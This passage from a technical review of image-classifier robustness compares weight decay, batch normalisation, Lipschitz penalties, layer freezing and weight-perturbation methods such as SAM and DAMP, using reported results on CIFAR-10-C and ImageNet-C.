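The nearest misclassified input is actually 0.63 away, more than five times as far. For positive inputs, the network computes $(3x_1,\ x_2)$, so its true Lipschitz constant is 3. The first layer doubles $x_1$ and the second halves it, but the product multiplies the largest factor from each layer as if they all acted on the same direction.

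Shrinking every weight by 10% lowers the bound from 12 to 8.7. It also lowers the margin from 2 to 1.46, so the safe radius stays at 0.12. Smaller weights alone therefore do not make this network more robust.

### Why the bound is loose for random noise

Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 added to both inputs has a typical length of 0.28, more than twice the safe radius, so the bound gives no guarantee. The network is still wrong less than once in a thousand times, because the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of only 0.63 and the margin is 2.

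The discrepancy grows with the number of inputs. Independent Gaussian noise on $n$ inputs has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt n$, as Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019) note in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*. But by Ford and colleagues' argument, only the component towards the decision boundary matters, and that is about $\sigma$. The Lipschitz constant measures worst-case sensitivity (Luo, 2025, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*), so the bound is calculated as if the entire length pointed in the most harmful direction. For a linear score on a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, the bound overstates the typical effect of noise by a factor of about 55, even when the Lipschitz constant is known exactly.

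For random noise, the sum of squared weights is a better guide. The average squared change in one layer's output is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W\delta\rVert^2=\sigma^2\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2=\sigma^2\sum_k s_k^2,$$

where the $s_k$ are all the singular values of $W$. Weight decay penalises this sum, so for a single layer it limits the average growth of random noise, while a limit on the largest singular value controls the worst growth.

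Many corruptions change an image in a direction that is neither random nor worst-case. Brightening an image by adding 0.1 to every pixel value moves it about as far as noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but always in the same direction, so the effect depends on how sensitive the network is to that direction.

### What weight decay changes

If rescaling the weights changes no prediction, weight decay must work through its effect on training. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, explain how. A linear rule's score is $\lVert w\rVert\,d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the signed distance from the input to the decision boundary. With labels of ±1 and the logarithmic loss, each example contributes

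$$\log\big(1+e^{-\lVert w\rVert\,y\,d(x)}\big).$$

The size of the weights determines which examples influence the boundary. When $\lVert w\rVert=5$, a correctly classified example at distance 1 from the boundary pulls on it about 22,000 times as hard as one at distance 3. When $\lVert w\rVert=0.1$, the two pull almost equally. Strong weight decay keeps the weights small, so the boundary depends on all the examples, and the weights approach the difference between the two class averages, as they did for large $\lambda$ in the two-feature example. In a ReLU network with $l$ layers and no biases or normalisation, multiplying all weights by $c$ multiplies the scores by $c^l$, so the same argument applies.

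Adversarial training replaces $y\,d(x)$ with $y\,d(x)-\epsilon$, which moves every example a distance $\epsilon$ towards the wrong side of the decision boundary. When $\epsilon$ is small, the classifier has to learn a wider margin, but when it is large, most examples end up on the wrong side and training becomes unstable.

Galloway and colleagues tested both methods on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack changes each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error. An L1 penalty is a form of weight decay that penalises the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares.

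| Training | Clean error (%) | Error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty (an earlier result) | 1.6 | 99 |
| L2 penalty of 0.05, starting from the class averages | 4 | 59 |
| L2 penalty of 3.25, random start | about 4 | 64 |
| L1 penalty of 3.25, random start | about 4 | 43 |
| Adversarial training | about 4 | about 29 |

The attack shifts the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of absolute weights. The L1 penalty directly penalises this sum, which explains why it does better than the L2 penalty here. Adversarial training performs best against the attack used in training. But turning about 20 well-chosen pixels white reduced the adversarially trained classifier to chance accuracy, while the classifier with an L2 penalty lost accuracy gradually under both kinds of damage.

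In a second experiment, Galloway and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pixel values within CIFAR-10 images. With 26% of the values swapped, a four-layer network with weight decay classified 63.1% of the images correctly. A 32-layer network classified 31.7% correctly after adversarial training and 15.4% after ordinary training. The small network has only 0.4% as many weights as the large one, so weight decay may not be the only cause of the difference. When small networks with and without weight decay were compared, weight decay improved accuracy at every proportion of swapped pixels.

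### Normalisation layers

Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input $h$ using its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ over a batch of training examples:

$$\tilde h=\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{s}+\beta .$$

Training adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Halving the weights that produce $h$ halves $h$, $\mu$ and $s$, so $\tilde h$ stays the same. Weight decay on those weights therefore cannot make the network less sensitive just by shrinking them. Shrinking them does make each training step larger relative to the weights, which acts like a higher learning rate.

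Normalisation also changes the Lipschitz bound, because it scales each unit by $\gamma/s$. A unit that hardly varies on clean data has a small $s$, so the layer magnifies that unit's noise. The large weight on feature B in the two-feature classifier has a similar effect.

In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) varied weight decay and batch normalisation separately. They trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 or 84 pixels across. They then tested the networks with Gaussian noise of the same variance as the clean images.

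| Image width | Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | no | no | 98.19 | 93.8 |
| 56 | no | yes | 97.62 | 95.93 |
| 56 | yes | no | 98.22 | 79.3 |
| 56 | yes | yes | 96.23 | 90.22 |
| 84 | no | no | 98.27 | 94.3 |
| 84 | no | yes | 96.99 | 95.69 |
| 84 | yes | no | 98.28 | 80.5 |
| 84 | yes | yes | 93.30 | 87.72 |

Weight decay raised accuracy on noisy digits and lowered it on clean ones in all four comparisons. It still had a large effect with batch normalisation, probably because only one of the two hidden layers was normalised. At both image sizes, the normalised network with weight decay did worse on both clean and noisy digits than the unnormalised network without weight decay. Removing batch normalisation therefore worked better than adding weight decay, and it barely reduced clean accuracy.

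On CIFAR-10-C, batch normalisation lowered a 13-layer network's accuracy under Gaussian noise from 64.5% to 43.6%, while raising its clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.0%. Averaged over all 19 corruption types, accuracy fell by only about two points. However, ready-made 16-layer and 19-layer ImageNet networks were about four points more accurate under noise with batch normalisation than without it, counting an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five.

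### Penalising the Lipschitz constant

Weight decay shrinks all weights, including those that contribute little to the network's sensitivity. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) instead penalise an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. Their estimate is tighter than the product of singular values because it uses the fixed limits on the slope of an activation function. Training alternates between lowering the classification loss and lowering this estimate.

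They tested the method on an artificial problem with two features and three classes, and on MNIST with one hidden layer of 50 units.

| Data | Penalty | Clean accuracy (%) | Bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features | none | 88.66 | 242 |
| Two features | L2 | 86.10 | 69.5 |
| Two features | Lipschitz | 90.56 | 67.2 |
| MNIST | none | 96.65 | 96.6 |
| MNIST | L2 | 90.58 | 9.49 |
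| MNIST | Lipschitz | 96.45 | 8.74 |

On MNIST, weight decay lowered clean accuracy by six points and the direct penalty lowered it by 0.2, for a similar bound. However, the direct penalty increased computing time from 56 seconds to 43 minutes, even for this tiny network.

The safe radius probably grew by a smaller factor than the elevenfold drop in the bound. The clean loss rose from 0.09 to 0.20 while accuracy barely changed, which means the predictions were less confident and the margins smaller. Pauli and colleagues also tested the networks on noisy digits and report that the Lipschitz penalty had an advantage when the Gaussian or uniform noise was weak.

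Strict bounds are much harder to achieve in large networks. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the networks behind current language models, to predict the next piece of web text. With a bound of 10, a transformer with 145 million weights predicted correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary one. Matching the ordinary transformer's accuracy required a bound of $10^{264}$.

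The calculated bound of $10^{264}$ greatly overstates the network's actual behaviour. On one large batch of text, the network's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. The constraints kept the internal values small, but the bound is too large to be a useful guarantee.

Newhouse and colleagues also show that the effect of weight decay depends on the training algorithm. Muon, a recent algorithm, changes each weight matrix by a step whose largest singular value is at most the learning rate $\eta$. Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ removes a fraction $\lambda\eta$ of the matrix at each step. Growth and shrinkage balance when

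$$s=(1-\lambda\eta)\,s+\eta,\qquad\text{so}\quad s=\frac1\lambda .$$

Under Muon, a weight decay of 0.1 therefore keeps every singular value at or below 10. AdamW, which is more common, has no such limit because its steps can have large singular values.

In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, two fully connected networks with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8 reached about 45% clean accuracy. The network with the lower bound was more robust to adversarial attacks. Newhouse and colleagues chose attacks that exploit the worst-case directions the bound controls, so this result may not carry over to fog or noise.

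### Penalties aimed at noise and at individual units

A penalty can also target the average effect of noise. Instead of averaging the loss over noisy copies, Alfadly and colleagues calculate the network's average output under noise and penalise the loss of that average:

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\ell\big(\mathbb{E}_\xi[f(x+\xi)],\,y\big).$$

For the first layer, they compute the average exactly. If noise gives a ReLU unit's input the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, its average output is

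$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/s)+s\,\varphi(\mu/s),$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. A unit with $\mu=-0.5$ and $s=1$, for example, outputs 0 on the clean image but 0.20 on average under noise. The method passes these averages through the remaining layers as if they were ordinary values, so it needs one extra pass per image instead of many noisy copies.

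Stronger noise in the penalty made predictions more stable but lowered clean accuracy, though only slightly at first. On MNIST, a network with the penalty was as stable as one trained with 21 noisy copies of each image, with no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Alfadly and colleagues considered only networks within 0.39 points of the original clean accuracy, and the network with the penalty was twice as stable as the best one trained on noisy copies. That restriction matters because their score counts all predictions that noise leaves unchanged, whether right or wrong.

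Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, penalised a property that has no obvious connection with sensitivity. The class selectivity of a unit is

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activity for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. The value is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Their loss includes the term $-\alpha$ times the average selectivity, so a negative $\alpha$ discourages selective units.

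Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of ResNet-18 at each value of $\alpha$ on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 categories, and tested them on its corrupted version, Tiny ImageNet-C. Discouraging selectivity raised accuracy on the corrupted images from 13.5% without the penalty to a maximum of 17% at $\alpha=-2$, and improved it on all 15 corruption types. Encouraging selectivity made little difference up to $\alpha=1$ and reduced accuracy at higher values. On CIFAR-10-C, discouraging selectivity helped a smaller network on 14 of 19 corruption types. The improvements generally remained when they divided corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy, so higher clean accuracy does not explain them.

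The less selective networks were more sensitive to small changes in the input, measured by the size of the output's gradient, and less accurate under adversarial attack. This is direct evidence that a network can become more sensitive and still do better on corrupted images. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that spreading information about a class over many units dilutes the effect of a corruption on any one of them.

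Noise can also come from the hardware that runs a network. Analog hardware computes with continuous physical signals and can use less energy than digital chips, but its components are noisy. Duque, Freire and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Analog Neural Network Robustness*, simulated noise on the outputs of a network's units. They kept the inputs clean, so their results concern hardware noise rather than corrupted images.

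When noise is independent between units, their penalty pushes units towards the flat ends of the activation function, where small changes in a unit's input hardly affect its output. It also shrinks the weights after the first layer. At the strongest noise, accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.06% to 56.54% for an ordinary network and from 95.62% to 90.85% for the penalised one. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small images of clothing, the ordinary network fell from 87.78% to 33.92% and the penalised network from 85.37% to 78.15%.

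The penalty does not limit the size of the first layer's weights, so the network may still amplify noise in its input. Duque and colleagues also considered noise that shifts all units in a layer by the same amount. This noise cancels if the weights into each unit of the next layer sum to zero, and a penalty that enforces this condition removed its effect entirely. The same condition in the first layer would cancel a uniform brightening of the image, but they did not apply it there.

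A penalty that helps on other kinds of shifted data can be too strong for corrupted images. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varies how strongly fine-tuned networks favour simple functions by changing a setting $\beta$, where lower values mean a stronger preference. Average accuracy on nine CIFAR-10-C corruptions peaked at $\beta = 0.8$ for two ResNets and at 1.0 for a vision transformer. On other kinds of shifted data, the best values were lower, at 0.7 and 0.9 respectively. The paper suggests that a strong preference for simplicity helps less with corruptions because they affect a wide range of frequencies.

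### Whether the clean cost is necessary

Most of these methods lowered clean accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that for some data distributions a robust classifier must lose some clean accuracy, however much data it trains on.

In their model, the label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. If $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, each weak feature alone is almost useless, but the sign of their average equals $y$ 99.9% of the time.

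An attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta$ can turn every weak mean from $\eta y$ into $-\eta y$, and the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean error of at most $e$ has an accuracy under this attack of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e .$$

With $p=0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate both on clean data and under attack, provided $2\eta$ is less than 1.

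The theorem assumes an attacker, and random noise has a quite different effect. With $d=10{,}000$, the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.06. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 barely changes the accuracy of the average, because it raises each feature's variance only from 1 to 1.0036. But adding 0.06 to every weak feature makes the average misclassify nearly all examples with label −1. So the trade-off could arise for a corruption that moves many features together, as haze does, but not for independent noise.

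Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that training on altered examples with correct labels can raise the error on clean data even when a perfectly accurate and robust solution exists. They study linear regression in which the true weights fit every clean and altered example exactly. The error can still rise if there are too few examples to determine the weights.

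Adding a correctly labelled altered example to the training data can raise a linear model's error on clean data. Suppose the target equals feature 1, and feature 2 is irrelevant. The features are uncorrelated and have mean zero, with variances of 1 and 9 respectively. Suppose also that the clean training data do not determine the two weights, so the learner picks the smallest ones, (0, 0), and has a mean squared error of 1. If we add an altered example with features (1, 1) and the correct target, 1, the smallest weights that fit it are (0.5, 0.5), and the error on clean data rises to $0.25\times1+0.25\times9=2.5$.

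Unlabelled clean data can correct this. Among the weights that fit all the labelled examples, Raghunathan and colleagues choose those whose predictions on unlabelled data stay closest to the original model's. In this example, their method gives weights of (0.9, 0.1) and an error of 0.1, which is lower than before the altered example was added. They prove that, in their linear setting, the method never does worse on clean data than the original model. The analogous method for neural networks uses an ordinary classifier to label extra images, then trains a robust classifier on them. On CIFAR-10, adding these images to robust training improved both clean and robust accuracy.

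A small training set can also hide a loss of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training examples, because it acted as a regulariser, and lowered it when there were many.

Part of the loss in clean accuracy also comes from the choice of training method. In Pauli and colleagues' experiment, weight decay lowered accuracy by six points, while the direct penalty reached a lower Lipschitz bound and lost only 0.2 points, so most of the six-point loss was unnecessary for reaching the bound that weight decay achieved. In Galloway and colleagues' digit experiment, the same weight decay on 56-pixel images lowered accuracy by 0.6 points without batch normalisation and 2.0 points with it. The necessary loss is therefore no larger than the measured loss, and may be much smaller.

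### Higher clean accuracy without higher corrupted accuracy

Conversely, a regulariser can improve clean accuracy but leave corrupted accuracy unchanged or worse. *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (Chun, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared several common techniques on ResNet-50. Cutout blacks out a random square of each training image, and CutMix fills the square with part of another image. Mixup blends two whole images, and both Mixup and CutMix blend the labels to match. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability to the wrong categories. ShakeDrop randomly perturbs the outputs of layers during training.

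| Training | Clean error (%) | mCE | Error with the centre blacked out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.68 | 77.55 | 46.01 |
| Label smoothing | 22.31 | 74.44 | 44.35 |
| ShakeDrop | 22.03 | 74.87 | 42.98 |
| Cutout | 22.93 | 78.01 | 29.72 |
| Mixup | 22.58 | 71.88 | 44.20 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 22.41 | 69.14 | 42.31 |
| CutMix | 21.60 | 78.29 | 30.09 |
| CutMix and ShakeDrop | 21.60 | 74.69 | 31.28 |

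CutMix alone ties for the lowest clean error, at 21.60%, but has the highest mCE. Adding ShakeDrop lowers the mCE by 3.6 without changing the clean error. Mixup with label smoothing has the lowest mCE, although four other methods have a lower clean error. Cutout and CutMix help greatly when part of the image is missing, which is the kind of damage they imitate.

The pattern is clearer on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. CutMix lowered the clean error from 16.45% to 14.23% but raised the average corrupted error from 45.11% to 49.83%. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images raised the clean error to 19.49% and lowered the corrupted error to 42.01%. Mixup lowered both, to 15.63% and 42.81%.

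Chun and colleagues list one figure per method, and small differences in corrupted accuracy might disappear if the networks were retrained. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a training method for corruption robustness, reports results for eight random seeds. Clean accuracy on ImageNet varied only from 68.2% to 68.5%, compared with 69.2% for the standard ResNet-18. Accuracy on ImageNet-C varied more, from 34.2% to 37.6%, compared with 32.9% for the standard network. All eight runs improved on the standard network on ImageNet-C, but the largest gain was more than three times the smallest. If other methods vary as much, CutMix's rise of 0.7 in mCE on ImageNet could be chance, but its rise of 4.7 points in corrupted error on CIFAR-100 is less likely to be.

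## Freezing or perturbing weights during training

Some methods change how particular weights learn. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, report that a network's first layers respond most stably to corrupted images early in training on clean data, and less stably as training continues. Freezing those layers early raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Accuracy reached 43.1% when the layers were instead returned to an earlier state and then trained slowly.

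### Measuring the stability of the first layers

Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on clean images and compared its features, meaning the outputs of a layer, for clean images and corrupted copies. One measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of $Z$ hold the features of one clean image, and the same row of $\hat Z$ those of its corrupted copy, with the average feature subtracted. In its common linear form,

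$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert \hat Z^\top Z\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Z^\top Z\rVert_F\,\lVert \hat Z^\top\hat Z\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if corruption leaves the images in the same arrangement relative to one another, apart from a rotation or a change of scale. In the first layers it fell steadily during training, and fell further at higher severities. In deeper layers it went up and down without a clear trend.

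A layer can have a high CKA without having learned useful features. For example, a layer that passed the pixels on unchanged would score as well as the pixels themselves. The decline may simply mean that the first layers learn to detect fine detail, which predicts the label on clean images but is easily disturbed.

The second measure estimates how much information the clean and corrupted features share. A scoring function takes the features of one corrupted image and assigns each of $N$ clean images a probability of being its original. If $\ell$ is the average negative log probability of the correct match, the shared information is at least $\log N-\ell$. This estimate also fell in the first layers but not in the last ones. Because it is only a lower bound, it can fall when the scoring function fits less well, even if no information is lost. It also includes anything that identifies the image,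 such as a background pattern, whether or not that helps identify the object.

Yang and colleagues froze first layers taken from early, intermediate and late epochs (passes through the training data), then retrained the deeper layers on top. This comes closest to a causal test, because the networks differ only in which epoch their first layers came from. When those layers came from early epochs, the loss rose less as the experimenters perturbed the input. However, the loss can rise less just because a network's predictions are less confident, so this result does not establish higher accuracy on corrupted images.

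Retraining the deeper layers can also reduce accuracy and robustness. Ruan, Gai and Zhang (2025), in *Feature Dynamics as Implicit Data Augmentation*, saw both fall when they kept first layers from late in training and either reinitialised or retrained the rest. They did not try first layers from early in training, so their experiment does not test Yang and colleagues' claim. Neyshabur and Roelofs (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found a similar decline in a different setting, where pre-trained models have effective robustness during fine-tuning but lose it by the end.

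### Two remedies

The simpler remedy, early-phase stabilisation, trains the whole network normally up to a chosen epoch, then freezes the first layers and trains only the deeper ones.

The other, asymmetric weight reversion, has three steps:

1. Train normally, and save a copy of the first layers at an early epoch.
2. At a later epoch, put the saved weights back into the first layers and leave the deeper layers as they are.
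3. Continue training with a much lower learning rate for the first layers, so that the deeper layers adapt to them.

On ImageNet-100, returning the weights at epoch 20 worked best, and the benefit shrank after epoch 35. Learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ for the first layers gave similar results, but a rate of 0.1 did much worse.

The table gives results for five kinds of network on ImageNet-100. Clean accuracy is in per cent, and a lower mCE is better.

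| Network | Clean, standard | Clean, frozen | Clean, returned | mCE, standard | mCE, frozen | mCE, returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 84.6 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 95.8 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| WideResNet-50 | 85.6 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 88.3 | 72.6 | 71.8 |
| MobileViT-S | 85.4 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 73.7 | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| MambaOut-femto | 94.1 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 60.0 | 57.2 | 58.5 |

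Clean accuracy changes by a point or less in every case, usually downwards. WideResNet-50 gains far more robustness than the other four.

The losses in clean accuracy are larger on the full ImageNet. Yang and colleagues list no clean accuracy beside the 42.5% and 43.1%, but they also combined each remedy with five other training methods, including AugMix, CutMix and label smoothing. Clean accuracy fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points in nine of the ten combinations and rose by 0.1 points in the other, AugMix with frozen layers. If returning the weights also lowers a plain ResNet-50's clean accuracy by two points, the 3.9-point gain on corrupted images outweighs this loss only when more than about a third of the images are corrupted.

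### Freezing layers that have learned nothing

Yang and colleagues also varied the epoch at which they froze the first layers of a ResNet-18, from 0 to 40. Every choice beat standard training, though robustness declined slightly as the epoch got later. Freezing at epoch 0 leaves the first layers with their random starting weights, so the benefit does not require robust features that emerge early in training, despite the paper's title. It seems more likely that training on clean data makes the first layers more sensitive to corruption, so restricting that training helps.

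Related work fits this reading. Liu and Gurevych (2024), in *Early Period of Training Impacts Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, did nearly the reverse. They began with all but the last layers frozen, then unfroze the others one block at a time from the top down, so the first layers kept their random weights longest. The best of many timings raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 3.25 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.78 points on CIFAR-100-C. A developer who had to choose the timing without corrupted test images might gain less. Clean accuracy dropped sharply when the layers stayed frozen too long.

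Freezing the first layers is an older idea. *SVCCA* (2017) proposed freezing layers one by one from the bottom up, mainly to save computation, and found that this also improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. No outside group appears to have replicated Yang and colleagues' results on corrupted images.

### Why noise on weights can stand in for noise on inputs

Instead of freezing weights, a training method can disturb them, so that the network learns to tolerate the disturbance. This can help with corrupted inputs because the first layer multiplies its weights by the input. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, make the connection precise. Let $W_1$ be the first layer's weights, and let $g$ be the gradient of the network's output $f$ with respect to $W_1x$. By the chain rule,

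$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_1}=g\,x^\top,\qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=W_1^\top g .$$

The size of the first expression is $\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert$, and the size of the second is at most $s(W_1)\lVert g\rVert$, where $s(W_1)$ is the largest singular value. Therefore

$$\left\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right\rVert\;\le\;\frac{s(W_1)}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\left\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_1}\right\rVert .$$

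If a network's output hardly changes when its first-layer weights change, it also hardly changes when the input does, provided the weights are not too large. Ma and Ying found a strong correlation between sensitivity to these weights and sensitivity to the input in a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST and a larger one trained on CIFAR-10.

Networks can be equally sensitive to their inputs but differ in how sensitive they are to their weights. For example, doubling the first layer's weights in a simple ReLU network and halving the next layer's leaves the output unchanged but alters the network's sensitivity to each set of weights. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves a version of the bound that first removes such rescalings. *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) describes three networks of different sizes that are equally sensitive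 to their inputs, although the larger ones are less sensitive to their weights.

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, start from an exact identity. For a single unit, adding $\epsilon_i$ to input $x_i$ has the same effect as multiplying its weight by $1+\epsilon_i/x_i$:

$$\sum_i w_i(x_i+\epsilon_i)=\sum_i w_i\Big(1+\frac{\epsilon_i}{x_i}\Big)x_i .$$

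For example, weights (2, −1) and inputs (0.5, 0.25) give a weighted sum of 0.75. Changing the inputs to (0.6, 0.2) raises the sum to 1.0, and so does keeping the original inputs and changing the weights to (2.4, −0.8).

The identity does not hold when an input is zero, because changing its weight then has no effect. Weight noise therefore could not have simulated the white borders in the handwritten-digit experiment, where the margin pixels were 0. The factors needed to simulate a corruption also depend on the image and the corruption, but a training method designed without knowledge of the corruption has to draw them at random.

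For a linear model with squared loss, we can work out what random factors do. If each has mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, the average loss is

$$(w\cdot x-y)^2+\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2x_i^2 .$$

Multiplying the weights by random noise imposes the same penalty as adding input noise proportional to the size of each feature. In the two-feature classifier, feature B is about a tenth the size of A, so the penalty hardly discourages a large weight on B. With $\sigma=0.2$, the error under equal noise on both features falls only from 24.1% to 23.4%, compared with 4.9% for the best ridge penalty. Adding noise to the weights is even less useful here, because it adds $\sigma^2\lVert x\rVert^2$ to the loss, which does not depend on the weights. In a deep network both kinds of noise can have more effect, because a disturbance in one layer changes the inputs of the next.

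### Sharpness-aware minimisation and DAMP

Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, trains against the worst small change to the weights:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\rho}\;L(w+\xi).$$

At each step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes the gradient of the loss $L$, moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and computes the gradient again there. It then updates the original weights with the second gradient. This leads to a solution around which the loss is flat. Computing two gradients per step doubles the training time. A variant, ASAM, allows larger changes to larger weights. Trinh and colleagues show that this is close to training against the worst multiplicative noise.

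Trinh and colleagues' own method, DAMP (data augmentation via multiplicative perturbation), perturbs the weights at random and takes no more computation than ordinary training. It splits each batch of images into several parts and, for each part, multiplies every weight by a random number with mean 1. It computes each part's gradient at the perturbed weights, then updates the original weights using the average gradient and weight decay. Trinh and colleagues prove that the loss on corrupted data is at most the loss on clean data with the weights multiplied by some set of factors, plus a weight-decay term. The proof covers only simple networks without normalisation layers, and it assumes that the loss is locally convex. They also assume that a network trained to tolerate random factors will tolerate real corruptions, and they support this assumption with experiments.

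After 90 epochs of training on ImageNet, ResNet-50 reached 41.4% on ImageNet-C with DAMP and 39.8% with SAM, compared with 38.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On smaller datasets, additive weight noise did only slightly better than ordinary training, which is consistent with the linear calculation.

DAMP's advantage over SAM depends partly on training time. For a small vision transformer, 200 epochs of DAMP and 100 epochs of SAM each took about 41 hours and gave an error of 55.6% on corrupted images. With the strong augmentations Mixup and RandAugment, DAMP improved on dropout by only 1.5 points on ImageNet-C.

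Other groups have tested SAM and found gains of varying size. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) reports that SAM raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 48.1% to 51.5% on CIFAR-100-C and from 74.8% to 76.6% on CIFAR-10-C. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, SAM lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 69.5 to 63.9 for a vision transformer, but only from 89.1 to 88.3 for ResNet-50. The transformer's clean error also fell, from 20.1% to 17.5%, so part of its gain on ImageNet-C would be expected from its higher clean accuracy.

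The same paper compares SAM with adding noise to the inputs. On CIFAR-100-C without the noise corruptions, SAM lowered a WideResNet's corruption error from 47.1% to 46.2%, while adding Gaussian noise to the training images in occasional epochs lowered it to 43.2%. Perturbing the weights as SAM does was therefore a weak substitute for input noise in this case.

### Suppress and Diversify

*Suppress and Diversify*, from the same laboratory as Yang and colleagues' paper, edits the first layer instead of freezing it. After each of the first five epochs, the method scores the layer by how similar its outputs are for clean images and their corrupted copies, with a bonus for later epochs, and saves the best version. It then keeps the more stable half of that version's filters and replaces the other half with copies of these filters, with their channels shuffled and their weights flipped or transposed.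 Training then continues. The network never trains on the corrupted images, but the method uses them to choose filters.

The paper tested whether stable filters matter by switching off either the more stable or the less stable half of a trained ResNet-18's first-layer filters and fitting a new linear classifier to the output. The robustness gap was smaller when the more stable half was left on. On ImageNet-C, the full method raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 42.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.7% to 74.5%. Sending images to either the ordinary or the edited network, depending on the size of the first layer's output, brought clean accuracy back to 75.6%.

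### Which results share a training recipe

The table collects the ResNet-50 results on ImageNet. A dash means that the papers do not list clean accuracy for that network.

| Training | Experiment | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | *Suppress and Diversify* | 75.7 | 39.2 |
| First layers frozen | Yang and colleagues | – | 42.5 |
| First layers returned | Yang and colleagues | – | 43.1 |
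| First layers returned, stronger recipe | Yang and colleagues | – | 46.5 |
| Filters edited | *Suppress and Diversify* | 74.5 | 42.7 |
| Dropout | Trinh and colleagues | 76.4 | 38.3 |
| SAM | Trinh and colleagues | 76.8 | 39.8 |
| ASAM | Trinh and colleagues | 77.2 | 41.1 |
| DAMP | Trinh and colleagues | 76.2 | 41.4 |

The standard, frozen, returned and edited networks were all trained with one recipe, which uses 90 epochs and basic augmentation. Trinh and colleagues trained their four networks with a different recipe of the same length, so comparisons are best made within each group. DAMP is 3.1 points better than dropout on corrupted images and 0.2 points worse on clean ones. This is probably a much better trade-off than freezing or returning the first layers. ASAM is better than dropout on both kinds of image but takes twice as long to train.

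Yang and colleagues do not report results for the stronger recipe without returning the weights, so the 46.5% has no proper control. They describe the recipe as strong augmentation, which helps by itself. In their experiments, AugMix alone had an mCE of 71.7, or roughly 43% accuracy, and returning the weights lowered the mCE to 68.9. Much of the 7.3-point gain over the baseline is therefore probably due to augmentation.

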